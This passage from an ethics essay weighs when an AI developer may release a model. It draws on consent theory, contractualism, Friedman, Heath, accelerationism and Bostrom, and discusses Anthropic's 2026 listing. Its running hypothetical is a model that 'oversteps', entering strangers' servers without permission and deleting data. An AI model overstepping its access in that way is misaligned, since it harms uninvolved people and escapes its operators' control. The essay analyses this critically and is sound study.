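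Häggström rejects this for large projects, drawing on a 2006 article by Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, one refusal can stop a project, so almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead. If they don't have a veto, they can't opt out, and calling the procedure informed consent is misleading. Hansson makes the same point about everyday life. You could forbid me to drive in your town, I could forbid you to heat your house with coal, and we would all end up blocking each other.

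Giving everyone at risk a veto would favor withholding, because one refusal could keep the example model from every patient who wanted it. The developer also couldn't list everyone to ask, since it doesn't know whose server the model will access without permission.

Consent still matters where the developer or its customers deal with people individually. A hospital that knows about the 2% can agree to use the model, and it can ask a patient before letting the model handle her records. But the hospital's agreement doesn't cover a server owner on the other side of the world. Häggström thinks the companies would need democratic consent from the population at large, which raises the separate question of who has the authority to give it.

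### A fair system of risks

Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that good enough reasons can override it. He looks for a rule for deciding when they do.

A rule that permits a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh its total harms would let a factory endanger its neighbours' health for the profit of the rest of the country. A much stricter rule would permit a risk only if the person who bears it gains more from it than she loses. That would ban most traffic, since a stranger's drive to work doesn't benefit the pedestrians he passes.

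Hansson proposes judging whole systems of risks and benefits. I accept the risk from your driving in exchange for being allowed to impose a similar risk on you. A family may breathe fumes from a factory whose products it never buys, but buy products from another factory that exposes other people to fumes. Such a system could still be unjust if it protected one class and left another with dangerous jobs and hardly any of the benefits. Hansson therefore considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if the risk is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

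In ordinary risk analysis, the question is whether the risk as such is worth taking. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson gives the example of a Ms Smith and thinks that anyone who imposes a risk on her has to give sufficient reasons for exposing her to it.

Suppose Ms Smith runs an online shop and has never used the example model. After its release, the model gets into her server without permission and deletes a week's orders. The developer might tell her that she too will benefit from the medicines it helps to discover. The strength of this answer depends on her chance of getting those medicines, and fairness would probably also require someone to pay for the lost orders. With fair access to the medicines and compensation for losses, the release might well satisfy Hansson's rule.

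A risk of catastrophe is much harder to justify in this way. Drivers expose one another to roughly the same danger, but only a few companies can build a frontier model. The billions of people they might endanger can't impose a comparable risk in return, and no one could compensate the victims of extinction.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it leaves much open, including how large a share of the benefits is fair. Under the rule, the patients' interests can help make releasing the model permissible, but a duty to release it would need another argument, because the right the rule starts from protects people against risks that others create, and the developer didn't create the patients' diseases.

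### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists also think that we must be able to justify a risk to each person individually. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that they consider an action right only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on her own behalf. Many small complaints therefore can't combine to outweigh a large one. On this view, if we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann.

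When the outcome is uncertain, we can judge people's complaints by their prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what eventually happens to them (*ex post*). Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends judging by prospects. In one of Frick's examples, which Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

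If we judge by outcomes, we should choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because the other would leave about 1,000 children dead, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. Frick would choose the vaccine that might fail, because it gives every child better prospects. If a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the vaccine that might fail has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the other. If a child died, we could honestly tell her parents that we had chosen what was best for her, given what anyone knew at the time.

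Rüger objects with another case. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must decide whether he shoots at the box of ordinary glass and kills the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will live but be permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque instead, and disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger finds no reason why it should matter morally that the glass is opaque.

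Whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes matters less for the example model than one might expect. Suppose its release gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying from an overstep and a one-in-10,000 chance of being saved by a faster discovery. Everyone's prospects improve, so Frick's view favours release. About 100 people would die from oversteps, and each would have a very strong complaint about the outcome. But if the developer withholds the model, about 10,000 patients whom it could have saved will die, and their complaints seem just as strong. Judging by outcomes would clearly favour withholding only if the benefits were minor, for instance if the model only saved office workers some time.

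Both approaches have problems. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice as a dilemma: if we judge by outcomes, it is difficult to justify the risks of most public policies, and if we judge only by expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that a theory based on prospects can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. Such a theory couldn't explain why Ms Smith should be compensated if her prospects were excellent before the model reached her server.

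Frick's approach makes sense of the taxi case without adding up expected deaths. If a release carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person on Earth would be in the passenger's position and could object for the same reason. At one in a million, each person's complaint would be tiny, and a modest improvement in medicine might outweigh it. But individual prospects don't seem to capture everything that matters. They are the same whether 8,000 people die in scattered accidents or everyone faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying together, and many people would think the chance of extinction worse.

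### Release as a social experiment

Developers often can't predict a technology's effects well enough to calculate anyone's prospects, so *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. A company must run years of trials before selling a new cancer drug, but it can launch a new kind of phone to everyone at once without anyone knowing how it will change people's lives. Van de Poel bases his conditions for an acceptable experiment on the principles of medical research: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting persons, and justice.

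To avoid harm, the developer of the example model could start with a few medical institutes, as one of its directors proposed, give the model copies of patient records instead of the originals, and decide in advance what kinds of overstep would end the trial. It should choose institutes whose research the model could speed up, because a trial with no likely benefit wouldn't justify even a small risk. Respect for persons would mean telling staff and patients about the trial and letting them stay out of it where possible. It would be unjust to use poor hospitals to find the model's faults and then sell the improved version only to rich ones.

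This approach suits a developer that doesn't know enough to justify either releasing the model widely or withholding it from everyone. But the developer has to be able to stop the experiment, which rules out open weights. The developer would also need good evidence beforehand that the experiment couldn't kill everyone, since no one could learn from it if it did.

### Who must show that the risk is small

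Every technology imposes some risk. Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we endanger other people when we drive to work, and that we may give someone the flu by talking to them. He concludes that the possibility that AI might kill people can't be a sufficient objection on its own. He is right, but neither Häggström nor Hansson claims that it is. The comparison with driving rules out an absolute right to be safe from other people's actions, but it doesn't show that the risks of AI are acceptable. Driving differs from AI because we know roughly how many people cars kill, and no driver could kill everyone.

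A more troubling objection is that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no agreed basis, so a calculation based on any one of them cannot settle much. Häggström's estimate is in double digits, and he reports that Dario Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023. Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He admits that such estimates may rest on "made-up numbers with no further justification".

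A developer still can't ignore the risk just because no one has proved it. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is unloaded. He would normally say that he knew this. But if someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably refuse, because more is now at stake and he should want stronger evidence. In Hansson's view, signs of danger that are too weak to go into a textbook can still be good enough to act on. The same should apply to signs that delay will harm patients.

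In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from building AI depends heavily on what builders and governments do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Builders can train a model carefully, learn to see what is happening inside it, add safeguards against misuse, and hold it back when something looks wrong. He says they can make the risk very small, though never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

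If Amodei is right, the table of repeated 2% risks is too pessimistic. If the first release carried a 2% risk and every later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 4% however many releases there were. He is right that developers have more options than accepting a known risk or giving up the benefits. The developer of the example model could spend a week on the fix that the manager left out, rather than release the model with a 2% rate of oversteps or never release it.

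But even if the risk can be made small, that doesn't show that anyone has done so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice and stop if it couldn't, and he asks for a much better safety case. Amodei himself calls for laws that require risk assessments and audits, so he evidently doesn't expect the public to rely on the companies' word alone.

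Amodei's reply also doesn't address the lack of consent. If the danger of the jump depends on how well the taxi driver drives, he has a reason to drive well, but telling his passengers this doesn't get him their permission. If anything, developers are more responsible for the risk when it depends more on their choices.

It is therefore fair to expect the developer to show that the risk is small. The developer decides whether to create the risk, profits from the release, and has the model and the test results. Ms Smith neither makes that decision nor profits from it, and she can hardly be expected to prove that a model she has never seen is dangerous. Häggström asks only for a convincing demonstration that the risk is small, not for certainty. A critic could fairly object to a demand for certainty, because nobody can prove a model safe, so the demand would amount to a ban, which would harm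 patients.

A developer can use tests to put an upper limit on how often a model commits ordinary oversteps. If a model completed 3,000 varied long tasks without overstepping, its developer could be about 95% confident that the rate on similar tasks was below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million tasks without an overstep. Counting successes is much less useful for catastrophes, which may never show up in a test. The developer would need other evidence, for instance that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe. This is easy to show for a program that sorts email, but it gets harder as models become more capable.

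## The view that release is a business decision

The commercial view holds that a developer owes outsiders nothing beyond law and contract. In a classic defence of this view, *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and has the job of carrying out their wishes. This usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the basic rules of society, in which Friedman included both law and "ethical custom".

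### Managers as agents of the owners

Suppose an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. Friedman says the executive is spending other people's money. In effect he taxes the shareholders, customers or staff and decides how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. He probably isn't good at it, since he was hired for knowing how to run a company, not how to solve social problems.

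The argument applies to the example model. If the chief executive holds it back for three months because of the oversteps, one person's judgement on an uncertain question costs investors money, denies the model to hospitals that would have accepted the 2%, and makes patients wait. If she releases it, each hospital can judge for itself, and citizens who think the risk too high can press for a law. Friedman expected the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He rejected it, saying that people who argue this way have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically.

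He is right that nobody elected the heads of AI companies to decide which risks the world should run. But declining to endanger people is different from taxing shareholders for a good cause. The owner of a quarry may not blast rock onto a public road, and hiring a manager doesn't give him the right to. Likewise, if shareholders may not expose a stranger to serious risk without good reason, neither may an executive who acts for them, and her refusal takes nothing they were entitled to.

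Friedman's own case for markets also depends on consent, because he approves of them on the grounds that all cooperation in an ideal market is voluntary and anyone who wouldn't benefit can stay out. Ms Smith had no such choice when her online shop lost a week's orders to a model she had never used.

Friedman's reference to ethical custom narrows the gap further. If custom forbids endangering strangers without good reason, a manager who follows him may sometimes have to delay a launch. The commercial view therefore depends on the narrower rule he quotes at the end of the essay, which allows a company to pursue profit in open competition "without deception or fraud". Even that rule would forbid the developer to hide the 2%.

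### What the market punishes

A defender of the commercial view can accept that outsiders matter and argue that markets already protect them. A company that ships harmful products loses customers to its competitors, damages its reputation and has to pay compensation. These incentives are real. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results. For a program that sorts email, such incentives may be enough protection.

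They are weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. If the example model oversteps 20,000 times a month, and one overstep in ten costs an outsider $500, outsiders lose $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. The fix the manager left out would delay the launch by a week and cost the developer, say, $5 million in sales. The fix is worth making, but a developer that pays none of the outsiders' losses makes $5 million more without it. Prices can also lead a company to release too little. If the model's research led to a cheap medicine that another firm sold, the developer would earn nothing from the benefit to patients and might shelve a model well worth releasing.

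Customers can't always protect themselves either. A hospital that tried the example model on 50 long tasks would have a 36% chance of seeing no overstep. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would almost certainly see none. Harm damages a company's reputation only if people find out who caused it, and Ms Smith may never learn whose model was on her server.

For the same reason, making a model safe enough to sell can be much easier than making it robustly safe. Customers soon notice a model that insults them or ruins their spreadsheets, so a company profits from correcting those faults. They cannot tell whether a model that behaves well every day would turn against its users in a rare situation nobody has tested. Competing companies gain customers through improvements people can see, and they may lose customers by being cautious. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*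 (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything.

Lawsuits have a different limit, which is that a company can't pay out more than it has. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day on the stock market. Imagine that a company of that size could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and that some extra safety work would lower the chance of it by one in 1,000:

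- Value of the work to everyone: $10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion
- Value of the work to shareholders, who can lose only what their shares are worth: $1.3 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1.3 billion

A company that served only its shareholders' financial interests wouldn't do the work if it cost $2 billion. Extinction is the extreme case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi jokes that Anthropic might kill everyone, but that its shares and bonds would then perform identically. Smaller losses can escape the courts too, since negligence law seldom covers purely financial harm like Ms Smith's.

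Friedman would leave these problems to legislators. But legislators need time, and they need to know what a model can do, which its developer usually learns first. Until they act, Ms Smith may have a moral claim but no legal one. Friedman could still object that executives who go beyond the law are guessing what the public wants. That objection is fair for contested matters, such as how to share the wealth AI creates, but executives already know that shopkeepers don't want a stranger's software to delete their orders.

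### Heath's middle position

The philosopher Joseph Heath defends a position between the commercial view and the responsibility view in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He agrees with Friedman that managers may pursue profit, but only because competition tends to use resources efficiently when markets work. A baker who attracts customers by selling cheaper bread hurts a rival, but the customers benefit. This requires that buyers know what they are getting and that prices reflect the costs to everyone. When these conditions fail, a company can profit without making anyone else better off, and the usual justification for profit no longer applies.

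The law corrects many market failures, but laws are expensive to write and enforce, so it will always have gaps. Heath thinks managers have a moral duty not to exploit those gaps. A company shouldn't push its costs onto outsiders or profit from its customers' ignorance, and it shouldn't fight regulation designed to correct such failures.

This asks a lot of AI developers, whose market has most of these failures. The developer of the example model would have to tell hospitals about the 2% and spend the week on the fix, because the fix costs $5 million and would save outsiders $12 million a year. Heath also answers Friedman's worry about unelected executives. They don't have to decide what is good for society, only to avoid profiting from known market failures.

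The responsibility view also concerns what the developer owes to particular people. If the fix cost $20 million and saved outsiders $12 million, launching without it would be more efficient. Someone who holds the responsibility view might agree to the launch but would add that the developer owes Ms Smith an explanation and probably compensation.

The two positions also differ over people who can't pay. A market can be efficient, in the economist's sense, while a poor hospital goes without the model, and Heath largely leaves the distribution of wealth to the state. On the responsibility view, the developer has to consider that hospital's patients because the decision affects them. It is also hard to see how any market could price a risk of extinction. Heath's account suggests that profit can't justify imposing such a risk, but gives little guidance on what could.

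### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies legally set up to combine profit with a wider purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, Delaware law requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

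Friedman's tax argument has little force against such a company, because he accepted that owners may set aims other than profit, as the founders of a charitable hospital do. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares could read about the balancing requirement on the filing's first pages, so delaying a release for safety wouldn't take money from owners who had been promised maximum profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the requirement.

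The form gives directors only a weak duty. Delaware's statute says they "shall" balance the three interests, but also that directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders are affected by the company's conduct or have an interest in the public benefit. A director meets the duty to balance if she was informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and didn't decide something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so Ms Smith would have to buy shares first. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

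Two boards could therefore reach opposite decisions about the example model from the same facts, and both would comply with the law. They must consider outsiders, but they can choose whether to put them first. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, whom ABC News also quotes, uses the sale of Twitter to show why this choice matters. Elon Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to other considerations. Directors of an AI company who have this freedom can't plausibly claim that the law forced them to launch a model they thought dangerous. The claim would be weak even at an ordinary company, since courts rarely second-guess a decision to delay a product.

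Much depends on who chooses the directors and how the company defines its purpose. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Buying a tenth of just the shares sold in the listing would have cost about $8 billion at the offer price. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate enforcement rights, but thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

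The stated purpose has also changed. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. A board could cite either wording to defend releasing the example model or withholding it.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general announced that on safety and security issues, its directors would have to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI could also halt a release. This is closer to a real duty. But the mission is for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, so the directors would still have to weigh the waiting patients against the people who might be hurt by oversteps.

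### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its founders sold another 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the total at a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic was to raise another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies such as Google and Nvidia. OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

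New shareholders can't force faster releases on their own, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the trust controls most board seats. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes this as insulation from investor pressure, while the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must trust seven founders to do the right thing.

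But investors can still sell their shares. The Paypers reports that the founders' combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost them about $15 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal incentive, but many employees hold shares too.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. That comes to $45–64 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year. With costs that high, Anthropic needs to keep growing, and releasing new models is an obvious way to do it.

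The money from the listing also makes it easier for Anthropic to delay a release. The company already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue, so it could survive delaying a single model. A serious accident would also hurt the share price. It is too early to tell whether the listing has sped up any release.

Listing gave investors a legal right to information that outsiders lack. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. On the responsibility view, a document like this is overdue, because the public bears risks too and, unlike investors, can't get rid of them by selling shares.

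### Where the two views part

Someone who holds the commercial view and someone who holds the responsibility view would make many of the same decisions about the example model. Both would tell hospitals about the 2%, since hiding it would be fraud. Both might begin with a few medical institutes, because a disaster at a hundred hospitals would hurt patients and ruin the company's reputation. If the fix worked and hospitals wanted the model, both would be glad to release it.

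The two views differ on whether the company should accept a loss for the sake of people who aren't its customers. Suppose the release is lawful, the hospitals know about the 2% and don't mind it, and most of the harm will fall on people like Ms Smith, who can't recover their losses. Waiting a week for the fix would cost the company $5 million. On the commercial view, it should launch now. On the responsibility view, it owes Ms Smith a better reason for launching now than saving $5 million. It might have one if patients would die that week without the model.

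## The cost of withholding and the accelerationist case for speed

If the developer of the example model waits six weeks, new treatments will reach patients about six weeks later, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Accelerationists think cautious developers forget these people.

Accelerationists make two different arguments for speed. The moral argument is that people die when useful systems are delayed, so a developer who has one has a duty to release it. The other argument is that nobody can steer technological progress, or that nobody should try. Like the responsibility view, the moral argument assumes that a release decision changes what happens to others and that whoever makes it must answer for the result. People who think nobody can steer progress reject that assumption.

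### Delay as a form of killing

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the moral argument for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

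This treats speed as a choice that people are responsible for. Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology, and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the future: "we are all responsible for what it holds." Yet he also lists "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he regards as enemies, which is hard to reconcile with that view. If letting a preventable death happen is murder, then a developer that causes a death by skipping a week of repairs is also a murderer. Andreessen's principle therefore can't justify release until someone has compared the deaths it would cause with the deaths that delay would cause.

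"Murder" is also the wrong word for a developer's decision to withhold its own model, because murder is intentional killing. The charge has more force against people who stop others from helping. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a child drowns does something closer to killing her than someone who doesn't swim out to save her. An official who blocks a useful model may therefore need a stronger justification than a developer that withholds one. The official might have that justification if, for example, the model would probably cause serious harm to other people.

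Andreessen has a stronger case against the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that we should guard against serious harm even before anyone has proved the danger. He says it would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire, and he blames it for the West's failure to build more nuclear power stations. The rule does ignore the harm that precautions cause when people apply it only to new technology. If a country burns coal because it fears a reactor accident, the smoke still kills people. But this is a reason to consider the dangers of both using a technology and withholding it, which a developer can do without giving up caution.

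### The argument that nobody can steer progress

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. His newsletter explained the theory that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and help it preserve and copy its own form. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps life find more resources. Capitalism is supposed to be another form of intelligence, which moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. The founders of e/acc call this tendency the "will of the universe" and want to speed it up. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them expect intelligence to leave biological bodies behind to reach the stars.

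Even if the physics is right, it doesn't tell anyone what to do, because a tendency in nature may be good or bad. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her body to nourish the soil. Supporters of e/acc also have trouble denying that people have a choice. If people can speed progress up, as these supporters hope to, they can presumably slow it down.

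The founders make a better argument about knowledge. They say society is too complex for any authority to observe fully, and officials who try to control it rely on crude models, so their interventions will often go wrong. Many independent experiments, they argue, are more likely to find good uses for a new technology. Andreessen makes a similar argument, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that the information a central planner would need is scattered among people close to the buyers.

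That is a serious objection to one authority setting the pace for everyone, but it hardly excuses the developer of the example model. The developer is deciding about one product, which it knows better than anyone else does, rather than planning an economy. And no one can learn about a risk of extinction by trial and error.

Both arguments were still current in 2026. *The Future Cannot Be Paused* reports that Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, sees restricting AI as essentially restricting mathematics. He said America tried to restrict nuclear physics in the 1940s and the Russians got the bomb anyway. Secrecy did fail, but governments went on deciding how many bombs to build and where to put them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. The newsletter also recommends building AI responsibly and deploying it abundantly, which makes sense only if people can choose how AI is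 built and deployed.

Andreessen now talks more about benefits that institutions delay. In a June 2026 conversation, published by the venture firm a16z as Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he argued that AI could widen access to expertise in fields such as healthcare and education. He said many of the biggest barriers were regulation, policy choices and infrastructure.

Some people who want to slow AI development also accept much of the moral argument. Amodei began as a biologist seeking treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and he joined the AI field because he thought it would speed up that work. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits, though he wants developers to slow down enough to be safe. Dean Ball signed a 2026 letter in favour of pacing AI development. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The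 Pacing of the Frontier*, he says most signers he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Presumably they expect progress to be even faster without the slowdown.

### The argument for a duty to release

That delay costs lives is not enough to establish a duty to release. The full argument goes:

1. Releasing the system would prevent serious harm.
2. If the developer withholds the system, that harm will occur.
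3. The developer can release it at an acceptable cost.
4. So the developer ought to release it.

The argument uses the moral principle in Peter Singer's 1972 example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who could pull her out with no harm beyond muddy clothes ought to do so, even though he didn't put her there. By the same principle, a developer ought to help the patients its AI could help, even though it didn't cause their diseases.

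The first premise is uncertain for the example model, because research has to become a treatment before it saves anyone, and trials can take years. But if the research starts six weeks late, the treatment will probably arrive six weeks late too, and the people who die as a result may not even be ill yet. The delay does no harm only if something else, such as the wait for a place in a hospital's trial programme, would have held up the treatment for those six weeks anyway.

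The second premise leaves out the option of limiting access to medical institutes. Most of the medical benefit would come through researchers, so the argument supports giving them access, but it doesn't show that the public must be able to use the model for everyday tasks such as tidying spreadsheets. The premise also assumes that no other company would soon supply the same benefit, and whether one would depends on the rival.

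Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, and concludes that innovation is inherently philanthropic. But if Nordhaus is right, a company that cares only about profit will withhold some models well worth releasing, because nearly all the benefit goes to others. A duty to release would require the company to launch such a model at a loss, at least if it can afford to. Accelerationists who trust the market to decide seldom argue for this.

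Harms to outsiders are harder to justify, because most people think duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients. But the stricter duty still permits some risk. An ambulance driver may run a red light to get a patient to hospital, though this slightly endangers pedestrians. She must use the siren and may not drive through a crowd. The example model's ordinary oversteps seem closer to running the red light, provided the developer warns people and takes easy precautions, while a serious chance of killing everyone is closer to driving through the crowd.

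### What drug approval shows

Drug regulators also risk patients' lives both when they approve a dangerous drug and when they reject or delay a good one. Doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In the 1980s, people with AIDS protested that the same agency's caution was killing them. The agency then opened faster routes to experimental drugs for patients who had few alternatives.

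The harm from a bad approval is much easier to see than the harm from a delay. Parents could learn that thalidomide had injured their child, but the family of someone who dies a year before a drug reaches the market may never connect the death with the delay. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay too much. An AI developer has the same reason, but it also earns money from a launch, so it won't necessarily err on the side of caution.

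*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should permit open-weight models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. This reverses the usual rule for drugs, whose makers have to show that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. Without such a policy, the commentary warns, businesses and researchers will have to rent AI they can't inspect from a few companies. This dependence is a harm of withholding that a count of deaths would leave out.

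But the commentary also relied on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within a year, Anthropic had a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. When the evidence can change that fast, and nobody can recall published weights, a developer shouldn't assume a model is safe just because nobody has shown that it's dangerous. The commentary is more convincing when it proposes, as a fallback, that developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings, and document why they decided to go ahead.

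Drug trials measure benefits and harms in volunteers, and the patient who takes a drug is usually the one who hopes to gain from it. AI developers lack this advantage. Their systems can harm people who don't use them, such as Ms Smith, whose online shop lost its orders. The faster routes to AIDS drugs are still a useful model because they gave early access to the people with the most to gain. The same reasoning supports giving AI to medical institutes first.

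### When a delay pays for itself

Suppose a model would avert *A* deaths a year, and its developer delays the release by *t* years. The delay costs *A* × *t* lives. If it also lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill *N* people by an amount *d*, it saves *d* × *N* lives on average. It pays for itself when

*d* > *A* × *t* / *N*

Suppose *A* is 6 million, an invented and generous figure equal to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide each year. A six-week delay would then mean about 690,000 more deaths, and a one-week delay about 115,000. The table shows how many percentage points each delay would have to take off the risk.

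| People the catastrophe would kill | One week's delay | Six weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | 0.0014 | 0.0084 |
| 100 million | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 10 million | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 million | 12 | 69 |

A six-week delay is justified even if it lowers the probability of extinction by only about 1 in 12,000. A developer that put the risk at 1% would need to remove less than a hundredth of it. If the catastrophe would instead kill a million people, the delay would have to lower its probability by 69 percentage points, which is impossible unless the disaster was already likely. And if the chance of extinction was only one in a million, no amount of work could lower it by 1 in 12,000, so the calculation can favor speed even when the worst case is extinction.

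The calculation assumes that the delay lowers the risk. A six-week delay would save no one if nobody used it to test or repair anything. Each further delay also has to be justified separately. If the first six weeks uncover most of the faults that testing can find, the next six might lead to another 690,000 deaths while reducing the risk very little.

Other assumptions are easier to dispute. The calculation counts only deaths, and only among people alive now. It gives a death from disease the same weight as a death the developer causes. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, the required reduction halves. The calculation also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to an event that happens once or never, and it ignores the possibility of giving researchers access while everyone else waits. Above all, the developer has to guess *d*, because the calculation can show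 how large a reduction would be enough but not whether six weeks of work would achieve it.

### Bostrom on delay and timing

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay would be an enormous loss. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should maximise safety rather than speed. For example, if civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

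In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would affect people who already exist. He assumes that it could stop ageing if it went well. About 170,000 people die every day without it, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have on average 40 years left to live. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

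(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

At a risk of 97%, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, although everyone would probably die on the first day. Bostrom doesn't say that people should accept this gamble. The result also depends heavily on how many years of life a successful launch would add. The limit would fall to 33% if it added only 20 years, and to about 2.4% if it added one. The example model would speed up research rather than abolish ageing, so even this reasoning doesn't justify taking large risks to launch it.

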